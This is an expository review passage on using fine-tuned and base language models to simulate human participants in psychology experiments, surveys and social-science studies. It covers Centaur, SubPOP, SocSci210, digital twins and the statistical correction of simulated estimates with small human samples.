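Like a simulated shopper, a simulated participant has to produce a whole series of choices, which is harder than predicting a real person's next choice. If someone picks option A for 55 rounds and then B for 45, the rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But a simulated participant that starts with A and follows this rule will pick A in every round.

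Centaur was tested this way, with its own choices fed back into the prompt. In one gambling task, it earned an average of 54.12 points, close to the human average of 52.78. In the two-stage game, some people repeat whatever paid off last time, while others work out which first choice leads to which second choice. Different runs of Centaur showed both strategies and mixtures of them, so it seemed to reproduce the variety among people as well as their average behaviour.

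Namazova and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion. In their first test, one of two options paid off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swapped after 50 rounds. People usually change their choice within several rounds of such a swap, but Centaur often adapted only weakly. In some runs it kept choosing the same option to the end, and in others it seemed to choose almost at random. The assistant version of Llama, which was worse than Centaur at predicting the next choice, adapted more convincingly when it played alone. However, no people played this exact version of the task, and the researchers instead compared the models with data from a standard formula for how people learn from rewards.

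Centaur was also compared with real people on a gambling task that its creators had used. Players there have either one free choice or six. With six, people try the less certain option more often in their early choices, because what they learn can guide their later ones. Centaur didn't show this difference, and its choices didn't improve over the six rounds as people's did.

The two results for this task may both be correct, because the teams measured different things. A player can earn about as much as people do without first exploring and then using what it learned. Matching the average score isn't enough for a researcher who wants to try out a new version of the experiment, because researchers use this task to study exploration.

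Centaur also made far more errors than people on a card-sorting test that wasn't in its training data. Players must work out an unstated rule and notice when it changes. Centaur often stuck with an old rule or lost track of a correct one. A formula designed for the test predicted people's choices better and played more like them than Centaur did.

The training method could explain these failures. During training, the model always continues from a real person's choices, so it isn't trained to recover from unusual choices of its own. If it repeats itself slightly too often, each repetition becomes part of the history on which its next choice is based.

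### A model of behaviour or of the mind

Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of human cognition. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argue that it does not reflect basic limits of the human mind and behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed greatly from people's.

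Centaur's creators found that people took longer over choices that Centaur was less certain about. A formula that used Centaur's uncertainty explained 87% of the variance in the logarithm of response times, compared with 75% using Llama's. Centaur's uncertainty can therefore help predict which questions people will find hard, even if Centaur doesn't produce realistic response times itself.

In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that a theory of the mind has to propose mechanisms, such as one for how memories fade, that rule out some behaviour. Centaur's method could fit almost any regular pattern, including memories that grow stronger as they age. They also note that Centaur's creators called it the first true unified model of cognition in an early draft but claimed less in the published paper.

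The lack of a theory matters less to someone who only wants a realistic simulated participant. Namazova and colleagues make this point with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. But another of Orr and colleagues' objections affects simulation too. Many participants in the original experiments saw pictures or had to respond quickly, while Centaur read a transcript. Nobody had given people the written versions, so some of the remaining differences between Centaur and people could come from the change of format.

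### Surveys and social-science experiments

Survey researchers have more often trained models on the percentage of a group that chose each answer. In 2025 Joseph Suh and colleagues built SubPOP, a dataset of about 70,000 sets of these percentages, covering various groups of Americans and 3,362 survey questions. They trained models to match the percentages on questions from Pew's surveys, then tested them on the General Social Survey. Training reduced the gap between the models' predictions and people's actual answers by up to 46% compared with other methods, and the improvement extended to groups that weren't in the training data.

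This is good evidence that a model can learn to estimate public opinion instead of just memorising particular polls. A researcher who sampled individual answers from these forecasts would still need another source of information on how one person's opinions are related.

SocSci210 contains individual answers from 210 social-science experiments with more than 400,000 participants. Akaash Kolluri and colleagues assembled it in 2025, trained Qwen2.5-14B on 170 of the experiments and tested it on the other 40. On those 40, the distribution of the model's answers was 26% closer to the human one than before training, and 13% closer than GPT-4o's. When the model was trained on some versions of an experiment and tested on others, the improvement was 71%. This kind of training could help a company that has tested three advertisements on real people estimate how they would react to a fourth.

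Ahn and colleagues then checked whether the trained models could tell individuals apart. They tested two versions from Kolluri's team, one trained on the likelihood of each response and the other on pairs of answers with one marked as better. The table shows how much of the variance in people's departures from the average answer each model explained.

| Model | The 170 training studies | The 40 new studies |
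|---|---|---|
| Trained on likelihood | 7.57% | 0.73% |
| Trained on pairs of answers | 3.65% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4o-mini, without this training | 1.50% | 1.77% |

Both fine-tuned models predicted individuals much better than GPT-4o-mini did on the training studies. On new studies, one did about as well as GPT-4o-mini and the other did worse. GPT-4o-mini is a different model from Qwen, so the comparison doesn't show exactly what training added to Qwen. But the fall from 7.57% to 0.73% suggests that most of what the first model learned about differences between people applied only to the questions it had seen.

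This result is compatible with the 26% improvement, because a model can learn that answers to a certain kind of question usually cluster near the top of the scale without learning who will answer near the bottom. On the new studies, predicting the average answer for everyone also scored 73.3 out of 100 for accuracy, compared with 71.4 for the version trained on pairs.

That version's answers had only 49% of the human spread, the lowest ratio in Ahn and colleagues' earlier comparison. This was probably partly because they ran the model at temperature zero, while its creators had used 0.6. Temperature zero is sensible for forecasting individuals, but it hides any variety in the probabilities the model has learned.

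### Strategy or lower confidence

Making a model less certain about everything can also improve its score. A Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Training Large Language Models on Human Strategic Behavior* (2026), checked for this in more than 2,400 simple games. Two players choose between two actions at the same time, and a table shows the payoffs for each combination.

The thesis first tested how well twelve language models could predict the share of people choosing each action. Larger models were generally better, but none was as accurate as an established formula that assumes people think only a few steps ahead and usually choose the action that seems better. The thesis then fine-tuned four assistant models on human choices. Their predictions improved, and when they played the games themselves, their choices also came closer to people's and to the Nash equilibrium.

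But when they played, the trained models had become less confident by about the same amount in every game, whereas a player who understood the games would be nearly certain when one action was clearly better and much less certain when the payoffs were close.

A made-up example shows why the score can improve anyway. Suppose 95% of people choose the first action in an easy game and 60% do so in a difficult one, and a model predicts 99% for both. The average squared error is (0.04² + 0.39²)/2, or 0.077. If training lowers both predictions to 80%, the error falls to (0.15² + 0.20²)/2, or 0.031. The model scores much better, but it still makes the same prediction for both games, and its prediction for the easy one is worse than before.

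The models in the thesis seemed to learn something about people when they predicted group choices, but they didn't apply it game by game when making their own choices. Researchers who plan to use a trained model as a player should therefore test it in that role, and check whether its uncertainty rises and falls in the same games as people's.

### Fine-tuned digital twins

Training a model on answers from the people it will simulate might teach it to distinguish individuals, even if training on thousands of strangers doesn't. The Columbia researchers tried this with their digital twins by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on participants' answers in Twin-2K-500 and using it to predict the same people's answers in the 19 new studies. In a separate test, Toubia and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on 500 participants' personas and used it to predict other answers in Twin-2K-500.

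Ahn and colleagues compared both models with their untuned versions. The table gives the individual signal in percentage points. This signal is the share of the variance in people's departures from the average that the model recovered from their leanings on particular questions.

| | New studies: before | New studies: after | Twin-2K-500: before | Twin-2K-500: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual signal | 4.31 | 1.71 | 5.67 | 0.52 |
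| Correlation between simulated and human item means | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Average error in item means, on a 100-point scale | 8.6 | 20.3 | 11.5 | 11.8 |

In the new studies, fine-tuning raised the typical spread of the answers from 63% to 93% of the human level, but the twins lost more than half of their individual signal and their average answers were much further from people's. The training would therefore have looked successful to a researcher who checked only the spread.

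Most of the new variety in the twins' answers probably had nothing to do with the people the twins represented. Because the signal measure depends on correlation, stretching the answers would have widened their spread without reducing the signal, whereas adding variation unrelated to the real people would reduce it. The variance of the answers rose from about 0.40 (0.63²) to 0.86 (0.93²) of the human level. If all the extra variance were irrelevant, the signal would fall to roughly 4.31 × 0.40/0.86, or 2.0 points; the actual figure was 1.71.

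The two results show that training on human data doesn't guarantee more faithful digital twins, even when the data come from the same people the twins imitate. Fine-tuning might work better with other data or training settings. The training data here were small compared with Psych-101 or SocSci210, and a model trained on answers to personality tests may learn habits that don't suit questions about news articles or hiring.

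In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, an earlier version of the Columbia paper, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) report that they tried building digital twins on Centaur but found the results unsatisfactory. They suggest that the underlying Llama model, their prompt format or the unfamiliar questions may have been responsible.

### Starting from a base model

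Base models have already learned from an enormous collection of human writing, using the same likelihood target as Centaur. Kang and colleagues argue that researchers should make more use of this, and call such models *persona mixture models*. The idea is that a base model combines many possible speakers:

p(reply | conversation) = Σ p(reply | conversation, speaker) × p(speaker | conversation)

The model's prediction combines predictions for each kind of person who might be talking. After "Hi, how are you?", the speaker could be almost anyone, so the possible replies vary widely. A few messages from a particular person narrow the range, and the model then continues in a similar style. On this view, assistant training replaces the mixture with one consistent voice.

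One study compared base and assistant versions of seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B, on five collections of English conversations. If a model has learned how people write, it should give a real person's reply about the same probability, per token, as one of its own. The base models came close to this, but the assistants gave their own replies much higher probabilities than the human ones.

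Assistant models playing users also revealed more of their preferences at once than real people or base models did. In a travel-planning task, each user had a list of preferences, such as outdoor seating. When the other side opened with "Hi, how are you doing today?", a real person and a base model both just said they were well, while the assistant model immediately asked for Covid-friendly places with outdoor seating. On average, real users and base models expressed about one preference per message, while the assistants expressed between 2.8 and 6.6.

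Base models' replies sometimes go off topic or no longer fit what the user wanted. To prevent this without introducing an assistant's style, Kang and colleagues designed *tandem models*, in which a base model writes several replies and an assistant picks one.

Base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on three of the collections, on a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely a set of replies resembles human ones, and the tandem model scored almost the same. The tandem model came closest to humans in the order in which speakers made requests, gave information and so on. For sequences of three such steps, its distance from the human pattern was 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.33 for the larger base models and 0.32 to 0.39 for their assistant or reasoning versions. Base models therefore had only a small advantage over those versions on this measure, and the assistant version of Qwen2.5 14B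 did slightly better than its base model.

The assistants might have done better with more guidance, since their prompt contained little more than an instruction to continue the conversation as the user. The tests also covered only conversations, so they don't show whether tandem models would make good survey respondents. They might not, since the base models that Grief-Albert and colleagues interviewed about the economy produced percentages no closer to the real ones than a uniform guess.

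### Which departures training reduces

Training on human responses is most successful at correcting a model's probabilities. It raises the probability the model gives to people's mistakes and minority answers, which should reduce over-rationality and excess certainty, at least on tasks similar to those in the training data. It can also improve estimates of what groups think, and Kolluri and colleagues report a 10.6% reduction in one measure of demographic bias. User simulators trained on real messages also become less like assistants.

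The evidence is much weaker that fine-tuned models can match a particular person's answers to new questions, or that they behave like people over long sequences in which their earlier choices affect what happens later. Fine-tuning can make a model's answers more varied, but the added variety may not match the answers of any particular person.

Excess knowledge is also likely to remain. Kang and colleagues say that even base models struggle to "unknow" what a persona wouldn't know. These models reproduce many typical human errors, but usually less often than people make them. Kang and colleagues are exploring a tandem model in which the assistant estimates how likely a person with a given background is to know a fact, and accepts replies that use the fact only that often. A simulated pupil with a 30% chance of knowing the melting point of aluminium would then get it right about three times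 in ten. The method would depend on good estimates of what real pupils know, which would have to be checked by testing pupils.

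## Using a small human sample to correct a simulation

A researcher who can afford to question only 100 people may hope to learn more from their answers by using a simulation. One option is to fine-tune a model on the answers and have it generate more. Another is to leave the model unchanged, use the answers to measure the error in its estimate, and subtract that error.

### Fine-tuning on a pilot study

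In *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model can learn from the few answers a pilot study provides. They used an experiment whose data hadn't been released, so GPT-4.1 couldn't have memorised the answers. The experiment had 929 Americans play robbers choosing between two beaches with buried treasure. A queen announced that she had installed new security, and sometimes said where, but she could be lying. Participants estimated the chances that the security was at the first beach, the second or both, then robbed one beach or gave up. A robbery had an 80% chance of success at an unguarded beach and 30% at a guarded one.

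The experiment had eight versions, with different announcements and treasure values. The researchers fine-tuned six copies of GPT-4.1, each on data from a quarter of the participants in one, four or all eight versions. They chose these participants either at random or as evenly as possible across ethnic groups. The smallest training sets covered about 30 people.

| Respondents | Distinct sets of beliefs | Significant regression coefficients recovered (of 13) |
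|---|---|---|
| People | 340 | |
| GPT-4.1, not fine-tuned | 19 | 2 |
| One version, random | 374 | 0 |
| One version, even | 244 | 5 |
| Four versions, random | 291 | 9 |
| Four versions, even | 278 | 10 |
| All versions, random | 308 | 7 |
| All versions, even | 338 | 9 |

Training on data from as few as 30 people restored most of the missing variety. For every ethnic group, it also at least halved the distance between the simulated and human distributions of beliefs. Choosing participants evenly didn't reliably help minorities, and the match remained closest for White participants.

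The simulated robbers also acted more sensibly on their beliefs. The original model nearly always robbed the beach it had rated most likely to be guarded. People did this only 24.7% of the time, and the two copies trained on all eight versions did it 23.8% and 24.4% of the time. These comparisons seem to have included the people whose answers were used for training, which would make the copies trained on more of those answers look better than they are.

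The copies reproduced the regressions less well. The original study used these to test, for example, whether a person's beliefs predicted giving up. Of 22 coefficients, 13 were statistically significant in the human data. The best copy recovered ten of these with the right sign, but also produced three significant effects that were absent from the human data. The untuned model never gave up, so two of the six regressions couldn't be run on its answers.

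A regression coefficient describes how one thing changes with another, and a model can produce realistic individual answers but still get that relationship wrong. The copy with the most varied beliefs recovered no coefficients. It had learned from about 30 people who all saw the same announcement, so it had no data on how a different announcement would change people's behaviour.

Generating more answers doesn't solve this problem. If a model trained on 30 people produces 929 answers, a significance test will treat them as 929 independent observations, and an effect that doesn't exist can then appear highly significant.

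A second human sample wouldn't have reproduced all 13 results either, since an effect that only just reaches significance has roughly an even chance of reaching it again. Without that comparison, it is hard to judge how bad ten out of 13 is. But three false effects among nine coefficients is far more than the one in 20 expected by chance if those effects don't exist. Wang and colleagues recommend such models for trying out questionnaires and planning sample sizes, but not for testing hypotheses.

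Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, had somewhat better results with 74 people from a South Korean survey about true and false claims on Covid-19. They trained Qwen3-8B on these 74 people's answers and had it predict how the other 1,392 participants would answer. They checked how 12 characteristics, such as age and faith in intuition, correlated with people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. The best fine-tuned version got the direction of the correlation right for 11 of the 12, but its correlations were 28% too strong on average.

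That version scored 0.85 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. The same model scored 0.80 with no training when it rated one claim at a time, and the difference could be due to chance. Another version, trained on the same people but made to write its answers as text instead of choosing from fixed categories, scored only 0.60. Among conservatives, the best version's score fell to 0.40, although that figure is very uncertain because the group was small.

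### Correcting the average

Statistical correction, also called *rectification* or *prediction-powered inference*, doesn't try to make the simulated people more realistic. It corrects only the estimate drawn from them. The researcher questions a small human sample, simulates those same people and a much larger group, and calculates

corrected estimate = average simulated answer + average (human answer − simulated answer).

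The first average covers the large simulated group, and the second covers only the people who were questioned.

Suppose a simulation estimates that 70% of a population supports a policy. A researcher then asks 100 real people, and 55% support it. The simulation of those same 100 people gives 68%, which is 13 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the population is 70 − 13 = 57%.

The human answers alone would have given 55%. The other 2 points come from the difference between 70% and 68%, which suggests that the 100 people happen to be slightly less supportive than the population. A constant error in the simulation cancels out, so a simulation that was 30 points too high for everyone would give the same estimate.

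The extra 2 points are useful only if the simulation can tell which people are more supportive. If it can't, they are just noise. Researchers therefore give the adjustment a weight, λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (simulated average for everyone − simulated average for the people questioned).

With λ = 0 the estimate is 55%, and with λ = 1 it is 57%. The weight that gives the most precise estimate is

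λ = r × SD(human) / SD(simulated),

where r is the correlation between human and simulated answers across people. If r is 0.2, the best weight in this example is about 0.21 and the estimate becomes 55.4%.

### How many people a simulation is worth

With the best weight and unlimited simulated answers, the variance of the estimate is

variance of human answers × (1 − r²) / n,

where n is the number of people questioned. Without the simulation, it would be the variance of human answers divided by n. A correlation of 0.2, about the average for the Columbia twins, therefore reduces the variance by 4%. The 100 people become worth about 104, and the margin of error shrinks from 9.8 to 9.6 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.5 they would be worth 133 people, and with 0.7 about 196.

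Chen, Guo and Li (2026) turn this into a planning rule in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*: the number of human answers needed falls by a fraction of about r². The simulated sample doesn't have to be enormous, since by their formula ten simulated answers per human answer give 91% of the possible gain.

Using the full weight of 1 can be worse than having no simulation. In the example, with a correlation of 0.2, it would increase the variance by about 50%, making the estimate only about as precise as one from 66 people without a simulation. The 55% from the human sample alone would be a more reliable estimate than 57%. A weight of 1 would reduce the variance only if the correlation were above about 0.47.

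The gain can be small in practice for digital twins. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, examined GPT-4o's answers to 68 questions from Twin-2K-500. The best weights reduced the variance by 4.1% on average, and the best weight was zero for 26 questions. Full correction increased the variance on 37 questions and barely changed it on another 21.

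Accurate simulations weren't always useful. The twins' accuracy on questions about anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, was the fourth highest among 14 types of task. But the best weight was only 0.01, because their answers contained almost no information about how individuals differed.

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo et al., 2025) used 100 human answers per question to correct simulations by four models, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini. The questions covered Americans' daily calorie intake, their standard of living and the Supreme Court. Before correction, the average error was 35% to 86%, depending on how the researchers had prompted or trained the models. After correction with the best weights, it fell to between 3% and 5%.

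Most of that improvement came from the human answers, since the average weights on the simulation were only 0.05 to 0.3. It is fairer to compare the results with those from the same 100 answers and no simulation. On average, adding the simulation improved precision as much as 1% to 7% more respondents would have. The largest gain, equivalent to 14% more respondents, was on calorie intake, where the model had a description of each person's eating habits based on an earlier answer to the same question. With the weight fixed at 1, all the methods lost precision, and 100 people gave only as much precision, on average, as 57 to 68 would have without the simulation.

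The value of a model's knowledge varies greatly with the question. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) estimates how many human observations a conventional prediction program would need to predict as accurately as a language model. The estimate was about 20 for Americans' hourly wages and about 600 for whether they owned a home.

Researchers may gain more by surveying more people on some questions than on others. Ye and Yoganarasimhan show that if all questions are equally important and cost the same to ask, the number of respondents for each question should be proportional to the square root of the variance left after correction. A question with four times the remaining variance should therefore get twice as many respondents. Ye and Yoganarasimhan predicted this variance from each question's wording, using a program trained on other questions.

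On the digital-twin data, correction alone reduced the average squared error by 3.6%, and reallocating respondents as well raised the reduction to 11.4%. In a political survey simulated with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 1.5% and 10.5%. Much of the benefit probably arises because people disagree more on some questions than on others, which would be useful to know even without a simulation. The method also requires a survey in which different people can answer different questions.

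### Dividing answers between training and correction

Fine-tuning can raise the correlation between the model's answers and people's, which makes correction worthwhile, but it uses up human answers that can't simply be reused to measure the model's error. A model that has memorised its training answers will reproduce them almost perfectly, so the measured error will be close to zero even if the model is badly wrong about everyone else.

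One of Choi and colleagues' fine-tuned models had this problem. It gave false claims an average accuracy rating of 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 4, while people gave them 2.04. Correcting the model's estimate with data from the 74 people it had been trained on raised the estimate only to 1.58.

The simplest solution is to train on some people and correct with the rest. Ye, Zhao and Wang (2025), in *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify*, derive a condition for when this is better than averaging all the human answers. If s of the n answers go to training, the remaining n − s must make up for the loss, which happens only when

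R² > s / n.

Here R² is the share of the variance in new people's answers that the trained model explains. Training on 200 of 1,000 answers is worthwhile only if R² exceeds 0.20, which requires a correlation of at least 0.45. If the correlation is 0.2, training on even 5% of the answers isn't worthwhile.

They tested the method by estimating the average rating in a large collection of wine reviews. Their model converted each review into an embedding and used a small trained network to predict the critic's rating. With 10,000 ratings, it was best to use about 10% for training and the rest for correction. According to their fitted curve, training on 5,000 ratings instead of 1,000 would reduce the unexplained variance by only about 15%, but would leave 5,000 for correction instead of 9,000.

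Training followed by correction reduced the variance by 48% to 54% compared with the plain human average, so it needed about half as many ratings for the same precision. Training without correction produced typical errors 2.2 to 3.2 times as large as those of the plain average. With only 1,000 ratings, prompting GPT-5.4 nano and correcting its predictions worked about as well as training.

Survey researchers will probably save less than this, because a person's opinion of a new policy is much harder to predict from a persona than a critic's rating is from the same critic's review. The totals also exclude another 10,000 ratings that Ye and colleagues used to work out the best split.

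Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 human answers about calorie intake between training and correction, and also found that most should go to correction. The error was lowest when 20% went to training. Precision was highest when 80% did, but that result was much less certain. Researchers can avoid permanently setting answers aside by using *cross-fitting*, in which they train several copies of the model and correct each one with answers from the people left out of its training. This reduced the error further in the wine study, but it takes more computation because each copy must be trained separately.

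### Which people and which questions

The people questioned must represent the population the researcher wants to describe. Chen and colleagues state that their method assumes the human and simulated samples are drawn from the same population. If the 100 people in the policy example were all volunteers from a campaign group, the correction would measure how the simulation differs from campaigners, and adding more simulated people wouldn't help.

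Even a random sample can be unrepresentative by chance. The 74 South Koreans seem to have found false claims slightly more believable than the other participants did. Correction moved the estimates from all four prompting methods to 2.11 or 2.12, when the true average was 2.04. One method's estimate had been closer to the true average before correction, at 2.02.

Each question also needs its own human answers. A simulation that overstates support for a fuel tax by 13 points may understate support for a speed limit, so the correction for one can't be reused for the other. An experiment needs human participants in every condition, because the simulation's error may change when people receive the message being tested.

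A correction for the whole population can also worsen the estimate for a group within it. When Krsteski and colleagues applied their overall correction to seven groups in the calorie survey, the error shrank for six but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. A researcher who wants figures for women needs enough women in the human sample to correct those figures separately.

The method also works for regression coefficients, which fine-tuning on pilot data failed to reproduce. In the wine study, Ye and colleagues used 10,000 human ratings and far more predicted ones to estimate how ratings rise with price. Their confidence intervals were about a third narrower than those from the human ratings alone. The correction did not make the individual predictions more accurate, so each new coefficient would need its own correction.
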